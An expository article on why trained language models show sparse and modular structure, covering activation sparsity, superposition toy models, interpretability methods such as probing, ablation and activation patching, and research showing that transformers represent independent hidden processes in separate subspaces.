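# Sparse and modular subspaces in large language models

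## What sparse and modular mean inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The usual training objective scores only these predictions. It does not reward the network for leaving most of its parts inactive or for keeping grammar and arithmetic in separate places, but researchers who examine the internals of trained models have repeatedly reported something like both.

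*BitSparse* (2026), a paper on storing activations compactly, reports that about 93% of the neuron values in the feed-forward blocks of Nemotron-H, an 8-billion-parameter model, were zero. This share barely changed from one batch of text to the next. A 162-million-parameter model in the same paper started training with about 50% zeros, roughly the share expected by chance, because random weights give about half of the neurons a negative input and the activation function turns negative inputs into zeros. The share then rose quickly to 82%, so most of the sparsity beyond 50% came from training.

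The division of labour between parts of a model is largely inferred. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026), a study of how models process unfamiliar inputs, summarises earlier work in which particular inputs activated predictable parts of a network. Some researchers took this as a hint that models learn modules without anyone designing them.

"Sparse" and "modular" each cover several claims, some of which can be true while others are false. Both words need clear meanings before we can say why ordinary training would produce sparse and modular structure, or whether that structure is general or specific to certain architectures, skills and ways of testing.

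### The residual stream and what acts on it

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers, which every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and described it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added.

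Two kinds of component add to the residual stream. Attention heads copy information from one token's stream to another's. MLP (feed-forward) blocks work on one token at a time, and in their classic form compute W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the token's residual stream. Each row of W₁ measures how strongly h matches some pattern. The function σ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which keeps positive results and sets negative ones to zero. This gives one number per neuron, and each neuron adds its own fixed vector, a column of W₂, to the stream in proportion to that number.

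A vector of d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space, the activation space. A direction in that space is an arrow from the origin, and a subspace is every point that weighted sums of some set of arrows can reach. One arrow gives a line, and two give a plane. Subspaces matter because they let components share the stream without interfering with each other. An attention head typically works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily write to subspaces that don't overlap. But the stream has too few dimensions for every neuron to have its own. Elhage and colleagues point out that one MLP block usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions.

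A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is French", usually as a direction. In this view, an activation is approximately a weighted sum, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a feature's direction and each α is its strength on the current token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and lists features that take curved or otherwise nonlinear forms.

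Researchers don't know the list of directions in advance, so they often train a second network to find one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns an activation h into a long list of feature strengths z, most of them zero, and rebuilds h from that list. The standard training loss is the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty, λ‖z‖₁, on the total size of the strengths. Because this penalty forces the list to be sparse, a short list of active SAE features is not, on its own, a discovery about the model. The open question is how much of the model's activation and behaviour the reconstruction preserves.

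### Five claims that travel together

The first claim is that few *neurons* are active for a given token. With ReLU, researchers can check this by counting zeros. Many recent models instead use gated blocks, which multiply one projection of the input, entry by entry, by a second projection that acts as a gate. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models built to be understandable, notes that such gates favour some pathways over others without enforcing strict sparsity. A nearly closed gate leaves a small number where ReLU would leave a zero, so any count of active neurons in these models depends on a cutoff the researcher picks. *CSP-Atlas* (2026) avoids the need for a cutoff by studying a small OpenAI model, trained on Python code, whose MLP outputs contain true zeros by design.

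A hidden state can have few active features without being sparse itself. If the direction for "French" has a nonzero entry for each of 4,000 neurons, a token that activates only this feature activates all 4,000 neurons. Barez and colleagues make the same point about SAEs.

In a weight-sparse network, most of the connection weights are zero, regardless of how many activations are zero. For example, a large matrix with a single nonzero entry in each row and column only reorders and rescales its input, so a dense input stays dense even though almost all the weights are zero. Activations can also be sparse when the weights are dense, as in the 8-billion-parameter model with 93% silent neurons. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* therefore distinguishes the two and treats weight sparsity as part of research on efficiency. One well-known hypothesis in that research is that dense networks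 contain small subnetworks that could be trained to match them.

A claim that activations use few *dimensions* is about where they lie over a whole body of text. Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings in large models concentrate in a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for other layers. Sparse features don't necessarily confine activations to few dimensions. Suppose a model has 1,000 features, each on its own axis, and each token activates ten of them. Each activation then lies in a ten-dimensional subspace, but the subspace changes from token to token, so over the whole text the activations lie in a union of subspaces that together span all 1,000 dimensions. Activations can also use few dimensions without being sparse, as when they all lie in one plane and both coordinates are nonzero on every token.

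The last claim, modularity, is that separate parts of a model serve separate functions. None of the four kinds of sparsity guarantees this. A model might use 7% of its neurons per token, but use the same 7% for grammar and arithmetic. Or it might use different neurons for each, but damage to one group could still affect everything downstream. Conversely, a network could be modular without being sparse if it were split into a grammar half and an arithmetic half, with every neuron in both halves always active.

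Sparse wiring between modules is only a weak guarantee that they have separate functions. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) shows this in a deliberately simple network of two modules, each with 25 densely connected neurons and its own handwritten digit as input. Only a fraction p of the possible connections between the modules was present. The task required each module to recognise its own digit and, in principle, to learn just one bit about the other's. For this network, a standard score for modular wiring is Q = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)), which reaches its maximum of 0.5 when no connections cross. A score above 0.4 counts as very modular and means that fewer than about one in nine of the possible cross-connections are present, yet the modules at that level were still only weakly specialised. Specialisation rose sharply only when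 p was close to zero, and it also depended on neurons being scarce and on the two digits varying independently. The network has far fewer neurons than one MLP block of a language model, but one counterexample is enough to show that separate wiring does not imply separate functions.

### Two neurons, two functions

Modularity itself comes in more than one version, and the smallest possible example shows why. Suppose a network must carry two quantities, a and b, each of which serves a different function. It has two neurons, with the values

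n₁ = (a + b)/√2 and n₂ = (a − b)/√2.

Each neuron responds equally strongly to a and b, so someone who recorded them one at a time would report two mixed neurons and no modules. Removing one neuron seems to confirm this. A later layer can recover a as (n₁ + n₂)/√2 and b as (n₁ − n₂)/√2. If a researcher sets n₁ to zero, these formulas instead return (a − b)/2 and (b − a)/2, so both functions run on corrupted values.

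Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates (n₁ + n₂)/√2, which equals a, and (n₂ − n₁)/√2, which equals −b (the minus sign doesn't affect the separation). Erasing the first coordinate removes a and leaves b unchanged, and erasing the second does the opposite. So a and b were already perfectly separated before the rotation, along two directions diagonal to the neuron axes.

So the network has complete subspace-level modularity, in which different functions use different subspaces, but no unit-level modularity, in which they use different neurons. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) test for a graded series of such levels and describe modules of this kind as "simply rotated off the coordinate axes". They object that researchers have often looked at single neurons, found them mixed, and concluded that the network is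 not modular.

Mixed, or polysemantic, neurons are also easy to confuse with superposition, which means representing more features than there are dimensions. The example has no superposition, because its two features lie at right angles in two dimensions. Adding a third feature would create superposition, because no third direction in a plane is at right angles to the first two. The essay *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives a case where mixing is the natural solution. A network that must multiply x by y can use the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, which requires neurons that respond to x + y and to x − y. These neurons look mixed to an observer who varies x and y separately. The essay does not demonstrate this in a real language model, and it grants that superposition probably accounts for a good part of the mixing seen there.

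The choice of axes matters more in some parts of the network than in others. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the entire residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. Its individual coordinates therefore have no special status, so it makes more sense to ask about subspaces there. Inside an MLP block, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special (a "privileged basis"). Modularity at the level of individual neurons is therefore possible there, though not guaranteed.

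### Reading information out and taking parts away

Researchers use a handful of methods to find out which kind of structure a model has, and much of the disagreement in this area is about which conclusions those methods justify.

Probing takes the least work of these methods. The researcher collects activations, labels them (singular or plural subject, say), and trains a simple classifier to predict the label. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. In the two-neuron example, a probe recovers the value of *a* perfectly even if no later layer uses it. A powerful enough probe may also reach high accuracy by learning the task itself. One check is to train the same probe on random labels and report how much better it does on the real ones. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the information is absent, since the probe may be too simple for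 the form in which the model stores it.

Ablation tests whether a model uses particular neurons or a particular subspace. The researcher replaces the neurons' values, or the part of the activation that lies in the subspace, with zero or an average value, and measures what the model can no longer do. Amnesic probing combines ablation with probing. It takes the direction w that a probe has found, subtracts each activation's component along w, and runs the rest of the model's computation. If performance drops, the removed information probably mattered, though the removal may have taken other information with it. Barez and colleagues warn that the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere if performance doesn't drop.

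A drop in performance is also limited evidence of what the removed part does. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the removal method on a system whose workings engineers know completely, a simulated 1970s chip of 3,510 transistors running three video games. They removed the transistors one at a time. In 1,560 cases all three games failed to start, in 1,565 cases nothing happened, and among the rest were some transistors whose loss stopped only one game. A transistor whose loss stops only Donkey Kong is not specialized for that game. It implements a small general operation, such as adding, that Donkey Kong happens to need and the other two games don't. Jonas and Kording therefore expect such a result to tell us little about a fourth game. Similarly, a set of neurons whose removal ruins a model's arithmetic could implement a more general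 operation that arithmetic happens to need.

Activation patching is gentler than ablation because it replaces an activation with the value it had on another input instead of deleting it. Suppose a model is processing "The capital of Italy is", and a researcher replaces one component's activation with its value from "The capital of France is". If the model now answers "Paris", that component carried information about the country, and later layers used it. Patching can thus show that a component is sufficient to shift an answer, while ablation shows only that the answer depended on it. The result applies to the layer, token position and pair of inputs that the researcher chose, and the model may be able to reach the same answer in other ways.

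None of these tests alone establishes a module, because a module must also be separable from the rest. Researchers test separability with a standard borrowed from the study of brain damage. In a *single* dissociation, damage harms task 1 much more than task 2, but this may only mean that task 1 is harder, so any damage affects it first. A *double* dissociation adds a second lesion with the reverse effect, and difficulty alone can't explain both results. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes a classic pair of patients. One could read all regular words and all made-up words but only 47% of irregular ones, while the other could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones.

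A single shared resource can explain some weaker patterns that look like double dissociations, without any modules. Suppose two tasks draw on the same resource, and as damage increases, task 1 suffers early and then levels off while task 2 holds up and then collapses. A lightly damaged system does better on task 2 than on task 1, and a heavily damaged system does the reverse. But the lightly damaged system is better than the heavily damaged one at both tasks. For a double dissociation to be convincing, each lesion must hurt its own task more than the other lesion does.

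Researchers have long disputed whether even a double dissociation is enough to show separate modules. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) damaged a network that pronounced words by way of their meaning, and found a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words although the network had no separable components. Lesions of equal size also had different effects, so a single striking lesion could mislead. Bullinaria replied that Plaut's result reflects different terminology more than a different conclusion, and that large networks with properly distributed processing show only single dissociations once the experimenter controls for confounds. In very small networks, single neurons can act as modules by accident. But Bullinaria also found an exception, in which uniform damage to a network without modules can produce a double dissociation between common irregular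 words and rare regular ones, because frequency and regularity make words robust to damage in different ways. Language models learn from text in which frequency and difficulty vary together in this way. A double dissociation in a language model is therefore strong evidence of separate machinery only if the two tasks are matched for frequency and difficulty, and if removing random parts of the same size, in several separate trials, does not produce the same pattern.

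## How superposition could produce separate subspaces

A language model has far more to represent than its residual stream has dimensions. The vocabulary alone often has more than fifty thousand tokens, while the residual stream of a mid-sized model has a few thousand dimensions. Superposition is one way around this shortage because it lets features share dimensions, but explaining how separate subspaces could form requires a further assumption about the data.

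### Sharing dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the shortage in a network small enough to understand completely. Its input x is a list of n feature strengths. Each strength is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes this list into d numbers, with d smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

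h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of W is the direction wᵢ that represents feature i, so h is a weighted sum of feature directions. To read feature i back, the network takes the dot product of h with wᵢ, adds a bias, and applies ReLU. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on their sparsity. When every feature was always active, the network stored the two most important features, each in its own dimension, and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features, as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

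When features share dimensions, each can add an unwanted contribution to the others' readings, which researchers call interference. For example, three features can share a plane as unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is −0.5. If the bias is zero and only the first feature is active, at strength 1, then h = w₁ and the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, so the network recovers the input exactly. If the first two features are both active at strength 1, each gets 1 from itself and −0.5 from the other, so the network outputs 0.5 for each instead of 1. If all three are active at strength 1, the vectors cancel and the network outputs zero for all of them.

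The triangle arrangement helps only if features are rarely active at the same time. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active with probability p, independently of the others. The triangle then has an expected squared error of 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The alternative is to give two features their own dimensions and always guess p for the third, which has an expected squared error of p(1 − p). At p = 0.05, the triangle's error is about one-twelfth as large. The two errors are equal at p = 1/3, and above that the triangle's error is larger.

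ReLU is essential here because without it, the triangle would make errors of −0.5 on the other two features even when only one is active. Elhage and colleagues show that a purely linear version of their network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. ReLU removes negative interference as long as only one feature is active at a time, and a slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference.

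Some of the damage in the two-feature case comes from the readout, and the information survives. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three vectors for red, green and blue. Any mixture of at most two colours has its own point in the plane, so a better decoder could recover both strengths. With three colours this is no longer possible, because a dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the same point as a salmon pink with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3).

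Features can also overlap much less in a high-dimensional space than in a plane. If n unit vectors share d dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))) or more. This minimum is 0.5 for the triangle, but only about 1/64 for many features in 4,096 dimensions. The number of directions that can fit with every overlap below a given small limit grows exponentially with d. Small overlaps still add up. If 100 other features are active at strength 1, and each overlaps the feature being read by about 1/64 with a random sign, the typical error in the reading is about 10/64, or 0.16. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that for on/off features, a ReLU readout of this kind can identify the active features in almost all random combinations of up to roughly d/log n features. A guarantee for every combination holds only up to roughly √d features.

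### Many small subspaces that overlap

Superposition can fit many subspaces into a space with few dimensions. If ten features share a three-dimensional space and two are active at a time, each pair can span a different plane through the origin, for a total of 45 planes. Every activation lies in the union of these planes, and the rest of the space stays empty.

If this picture is right, a straight line between two activations should quickly leave the model's normal range, unless the same features are active at both ends. Suppose one prompt activates features A and B and another activates C and D. The point halfway between their activations contains all four features at half strength, so it generally lies on none of the 45 planes. A real model would have a softer limit on the number of active features, perhaps around a hundred per token, but the midpoint of two unrelated activations would still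 have about twice the usual number.

Experiments on real models partly fit this. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes regions of activation space within which a model's output barely changes. In Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, a straight line between two prompts' activations typically crossed only one boundary between such regions, although hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign between its ends. According to *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026), natural activations, unlike synthetic ones with similar statistics, lie in distinct basins towards which a model's layers pull nearby points.

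So real activations seem to occupy particular regions of activation space, but sparse sums are only one possible reason. Another is that activations lie on a curved surface, since a straight line between two points on a circle also leaves the circle. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) summarises earlier work in which moving activations along a curved surface changed a model's choices smoothly, while leaving the surface could destroy its fluency. The pull towards basins also complicates the test, because later layers may correct an abnormal activation before it affects the output.

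Even if a model's activations lie in a union of subspaces, that doesn't make the subspaces modules, because they overlap. Feature A shares one plane with feature B, another with feature C, and so on. Erasing any one of these planes damages every plane that crosses it.

### From packing to modules

Modules can form only if the features come in groups. The toy model provides some evidence for this, because which features share a dimension depends on which ones occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with ten dimensions on two sets of ten features, where the features in each set were active or inactive together. The network gave features in the same set nearly perpendicular directions, so the overlaps were between features from different sets. When features never occurred together, the network tended to put them in opposite directions.

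Huang and Hahn (2025) argue in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* that mutual exclusion may be a more fundamental condition for superposition than sparsity. If the previous token is "the", it can't be any other token, so the features for different previous tokens are never active together and can share a few dimensions without interfering. But the previous token and the subject of the sentence are present at the same time, so overlap between their features would constantly cause errors. Each group of mutually exclusive features should therefore pack tightly into its own subspace, orthogonal to the subspaces of other groups.

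They tested this with 40 features in two groups of 20 and a network with 12 dimensions. Each group had a 25% chance of having no active feature. Otherwise, exactly one of its features was active, with a random strength. The trained network left 5.9% of the variance unexplained. Features overlapped within each group but were always orthogonal to those in the other group. Each group occupied five dimensions, leaving two of the 12 unused.

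Further runs changed the groups and the amount of room:

| Features | Dimensions | How often a group is inactive | Variance unexplained | Resulting geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups of 20 | 12 | 25% | 5.9% | Groups orthogonal |
| Two groups of 20 | 12 | 75% | 3.5% | Some overlap between groups |
| Groups of 5, 15, 5 and 15 | 10 | 25% | 16.6% | The two groups of 15 share dimensions |
| Groups of 5, 15, 5 and 15 | 16 | 25% | 1.6% | Groups orthogonal, with orthogonality inside groups too |
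| Groups of 40, 80, 120 and 160 | 64 | 25% | 3.3% | Groups orthogonal |

The second row is the most informative. When each group is inactive 25% of the time, both are active on 56% of inputs, so overlap between them would often cause interference. When each is inactive 75% of the time, both are active on only 6% of inputs, and they start to overlap.

This argument predicts something closer to one subspace per variable than one per skill, so it does not easily explain a grammar module or an arithmetic module. Features for French poetry and features for Python code are rarely active on the same token, so they should share dimensions. Variables that a model uses at the same time, such as the previous token, the position in the text and the topic, should get separate subspaces. Two skills would get separate subspaces only if the model often used both at once.

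It also predicts modularity only at the level of subspaces, because the toy network's h, like the residual stream, has no special coordinates for a group to line up with.

The second condition is that the groups must be independent, so that knowing what is active in one group doesn't help predict what is active in the other. This condition is easy to miss because the toy data satisfy it automatically. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied correlated features from real text by training a network of the same form on lists of which of 10,000 common words occurred in each passage of Wikipedia. Interference often helped this network. For example, "December" makes "Christmas" more likely, so if their directions overlap, the presence of one helps the network reconstruct the other. The network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when it was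 the only word in the input, but the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained it.

Prieto and colleagues found that related words clustered together most clearly when dimensions were scarce, or when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is also common in language models. This is because a model that exploits correlations between features can use smaller weights. Its total squared weight can be as low as roughly the number of dimensions, whereas storing every feature at full length and filtering out interference requires a total roughly equal to the number of features.

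Elhage and colleagues had seen a version of this in their toy model, where correlated features that couldn't be orthogonal ended up side by side. Features found in language models look more like the Wikipedia case than the regular geometry of the toy model. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) cites earlier plots in which related SAE features formed neighbourhoods. So frequent co-occurrence pushes features apart when they are independent and there is enough room, but it can draw them together when one helps to predict the other, as is very common in text.

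### Features that need more than one dimension

So far each feature has been a single direction, but some features seem to need a plane. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. A map, for example, might be reducible because its latitude and longitude are two independent features.

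To find candidates, they grouped the directions of sparse autoencoders by similarity. The sparsity penalty favors learning many directions within a plane, because if an autoencoder learned only two, both would usually be active. These many directions show up as a cluster. Among 1,000 clusters from GPT-2, the cluster for days of the week ranked 9th on a combined irreducibility score, years of the twentieth century ranked 15th, and months ranked 28th. In all three, the points lay around a circle in calendar order.

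Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions, while Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers moved the activation for the starting day to another day's position on the circle, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation did, especially for weekdays. GPT-2 also has the circles but can't use them to answer these questions. It got only 8 weekday and 10 month questions right, about what guessing would give.

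A circle can arise for at least two reasons. The months formed a circle in Prieto and colleagues' word lists before any training, because January occurs more often near February than near August, and their trained network inherited it. But circles also appear in networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic), where the inputs have no such correlations and the network needs sines and cosines to compute the answer. In a similar experiment, they trained a network to say in which direction one American city lies from another, and it learned a two-dimensional map. Keeping only the map's subspace reduced accuracy from 97.9% to 93.2%, while removing only that subspace reduced it to 22.4%. The interventions in Mistral and Llama show that those models use their weekday circles, however the circles arose.

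Huang and Hahn suggest that each of their groups can count as one multi-dimensional feature in this sense, but the groups fit the definition only loosely. Engels and colleagues call a set of mutually exclusive features, such as breeds of dog, *reducible* because its parts never occur together. The weekday circle is more than a list of seven exclusive options because the order of the days matters. In Mistral, "very late on Monday" lies between Monday and Tuesday.

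It is unclear how common such features are. Engels and colleagues found few and didn't know why. They suggested that their clustering might be too weak or that most such features might have more than two dimensions. Others have since described more candidates. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports near-circular loops for cyclic concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) studies curved structures for temperature and colour in the same model.

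### Superposition in real models

The most direct large-scale test concerns packing. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses a variant of the toy model to predict how a language model's loss should fall as the width d of its residual stream grows. If the model stores only its most frequent features, without overlap, the loss depends on how common the dropped features are. If it stores all its features with overlap, the loss comes mainly from the squared overlaps, which shrink in proportion to 1/d over a wide range of feature frequencies.

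They then examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that turns the final activation into predictions. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/d. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as d to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted −1.

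This is decent evidence that language models pack token directions into a crowded space. But some overlap is unavoidable when there are more tokens than dimensions, and randomly chosen directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/d. The loss is a more demanding test, though wider models are usually deeper too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model the loss from the transformer's layers, and that the exponent would be near 1 only if this part of the loss behaves similarly.

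The average squared overlap can't show whether directions form groups either. Suppose the directions fall into two equal groups, each spread randomly over its own half of the dimensions. Half of all pairs then have no overlap, and the other half have an average squared overlap of 2/d. The overall average is still 1/d, the same as if all the directions were spread randomly over all d dimensions.

The evidence is weaker for features more abstract than tokens, because nobody has the true list of those features. Sparse autoencoders produce long lists of interpretable features, but Barez and colleagues point out that such methods can do so even without superposition, and they still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. More worryingly, the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that autoencoders whose directions barely moved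 from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

The toy models also concern how features are stored rather than the functions that modularity is about. Shi and colleagues describe a proof that, for certain families of logical tasks, a fixed-depth network needs more width to compute the answers than a layer needs to store them. An arrangement of features that works for storage may therefore be packed too tightly for the layers that compute with it.

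The biggest gap in the argument is its assumption that text is grouped. Huang and Hahn built the groups into their toy data, so their experiment shows what a network does with grouped data but not whether text is grouped. For some variables, the exclusion half of the assumption is true by definition, since a token has exactly one predecessor. Independence is much harder to defend, because the previous token helps predict the current one and the topic helps predict both. Prieto and colleagues saw features move together under this kind of correlation. Huang and Hahn's method for searching trained models, neighbor distance minimization, allows for this by looking for subspaces that are as independent as possible, even if no strict groups exist.

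## How compression could produce separate subspaces

Superposition can separate groups of features when dimensions are scarce. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) propose a cause that doesn't depend on scarcity. When several hidden processes produce a text in parallel, a network needs far fewer dimensions to track each process in its own subspace than to track every combination of them. Their "factored world hypothesis" is that ordinary training favours separate subspaces even when the network has dimensions to spare, and even when separation makes its predictions somewhat less accurate. In this account the compression comes from training alone, whereas the designers of the white-box transformer build it into the architecture.

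### What the past reveals about the future

To predict well, a network needs whatever information the text so far gives about the text to come. Shai and colleagues call the vector that holds this information the predictive vector. Two contexts with the same predictive vector lead to the same predictions about all future tokens, so an ideal predictor can discard everything else about them.

The predictive vector's contents depend on the source of the text. The usual idealised source is a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between a set of hidden states and emits a token at each step. An observer sees only the tokens. For such a source, the predictive vector lists the probability of each hidden state, and researchers call it a belief.

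*The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition* (Ray, Riechers and Shai, 2026) works through a small example in which a source repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. The source has three hidden states, one for each position in the pattern. An observer who doesn't know where it starts gives each state a probability of 1/3. If the first token is a 1, the source was either at the step that always emits 1 or at the random step, which emits 1 half the time. The first option is twice as likely, so the next token will be the random bit with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the next token is also a 1, it must be the random bit, so the observer knows where the source is in its cycle.

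This belief consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so any two determine the third, and the belief is a point in a triangle. In general, a belief over d states varies in d − 1 dimensions. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) found that transformers trained on sources of this kind represent the belief linearly in the residual stream.

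The representation is probably only approximate. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained a small transformer for 100 million steps on a three-state source called Mess3. A linear probe's error in recovering the exact beliefs fell for tens of millions of steps, then rose and began to level off.

### Counting the dimensions

Now suppose that two sources run side by side, each with two hidden states. Let p be the probability that source 1 is in its first state, and q the same for source 2. If the two are independent given what the observer has seen, the joint belief over the four combinations of states is

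(pq, p(1 − q), (1 − p)q, (1 − p)(1 − q)).

These four numbers add up to one, so they vary in three dimensions. The factored form stores only p and q, each along its own direction, so it varies in two dimensions.

Both forms contain the same information here. Adding the first two joint probabilities gives p, and adding the first and third gives q. Multiplying p or 1 − p by q or 1 − q recovers each joint probability. As p and q change, the joint beliefs trace out a two-dimensional surface, which curves through all three dimensions because the joint probabilities are products. In the factored form, the same surface is a flat square.

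The flattening loses information when beliefs about the two sources are correlated. Suppose the observer knows that the sources are either both in their first state or both in their second, with equal probability. The joint belief is then (1/2, 0, 0, 1/2). If the observer instead knows nothing about either source, the joint belief is (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4). In both cases p and q are 1/2, so the factored form can't distinguish the two cases, although in the first, learning the state of one source would reveal the state of the other.

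The number of dimensions saved grows quickly with the number of sources, which Shai and colleagues call factors. N factors with three states each have 3^N combinations, so the joint belief varies in 3^N − 1 dimensions. The factored form needs 3 − 1 = 2 dimensions per factor, or 2N in total. Two factors take 8 dimensions jointly and 4 separately, while ten factors take 59,048 jointly and 20 separately. In general, if factor n has dₙ states, the joint form needs d₁d₂⋯d_N − 1 dimensions and the factored form needs (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + ⋯ + (d_N − 1).

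The factored form loses nothing if the factors are *conditionally independent*. Each token x has a matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ that updates the belief when the token appears, and the condition is that this matrix splits into one part per factor:

T⁽ˣ⁾ = T₁⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ T₂⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ … ⊗ T_N⁽ˣ⁾.

The symbol ⊗, the tensor product, combines matrices for single factors into a matrix for all their combinations. The condition means that an observer who has seen the token can update the belief about each factor without using the beliefs about the others. If the initial belief is a product, as in the formula with p and q, every later belief is also a product. Factors may still influence each other, because the output of one source can change how another source moves, as long as the observer can read that output from the token.

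### Five hidden processes in one stream of tokens

Shai and colleagues built such data from five factors. Three were Mess3 processes, which have three hidden states and three possible outputs. At each step, a Mess3 process stayed in its state with probability 0.7 or moved to each of the other two with probability 0.15, then emitted the output matching its current state with probability 0.6. The other two factors were Bloch Walks, which have four possible outputs and a hidden state that is a point in a disc, so each one's predictive vector also varies in two dimensions.

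At each step, the five outputs together determined a single token. There are 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations, and a marker for the start of the sequence brought the vocabulary to 433. The network received the tokens as arbitrary integers, so nothing about token 347, for example, indicated that it stood for five separate outputs.

The main network was a transformer with four layers, a residual stream of 120 dimensions and 480 neurons in each MLP block. It trained on sequences of eight tokens with the standard next-token loss. Weight decay can't explain the results, because training didn't use it.

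After training, a linear map from the residual stream recovered the predictive vectors of all five factors. Either form would allow this, because one can also read each factor from the joint form by adding up probabilities, as with p and q. But the two forms predict different numbers of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variance in the activations: 10 for the factored form and 135 for the joint form. The activations needed about 100 before training. During training this number dropped below 10, then rose slightly and settled at 11.

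Five planes could still overlap in an eleven-dimensional space, so Shai and colleagues tested directly whether they were separate. They varied one factor's outputs while holding the other four factors' sequences fixed, then subtracted the average activation for each set of fixed sequences. The remaining variation came from the one factor, and its main directions gave a candidate subspace for that factor.

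By the end of training, the subspaces of the five factors had 14 dimensions in total when measured separately and 12 when measured together, so they shared few directions. This doesn't show that they were orthogonal, since two lines 60 degrees apart also span two dimensions. A better measure of overlap is the average squared cosine of the angles between two subspaces, which is 0 if they are orthogonal and 1 if one contains the other. This overlap was substantial in the untrained network and fell markedly for all ten pairs of factors, though only in the first two directions of each. Those two directions were enough to recover most of each factor's predictive geometry. The separation was approximate, and the Bloch Walks each spread over up to four dimensions instead of two.

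The separation started at the token embeddings, before any layer had acted. The trained embeddings varied in about 12 directions, the number needed to encode the five outputs separately: two for each Mess3 output and three for each Bloch Walk output.

Directions within a factor's plane overlap even without superposition. The three corners of an ideal Mess3 triangle lie 120 degrees apart around its centre, as do three features that share a plane in superposition. But a belief over three states needs only a plane, because the three probabilities must sum to one. Shai and colleagues take this as evidence against the assumption, which motivates sparse autoencoders, that concepts would all be orthogonal if a network had enough dimensions. Overlapping directions in a language model therefore don't by themselves show that the model has too few dimensions.

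In another experiment, the five factors formed a chain in which each factor's output changed the rules for the next. The second Mess3 process, for instance, switched among three settings depending on what the first had just emitted. The factors' states were now correlated, but the factors were still conditionally independent, and the activations again settled at about 10 dimensions. This case is important for language, where hidden variables are unlikely to be independent of each other.

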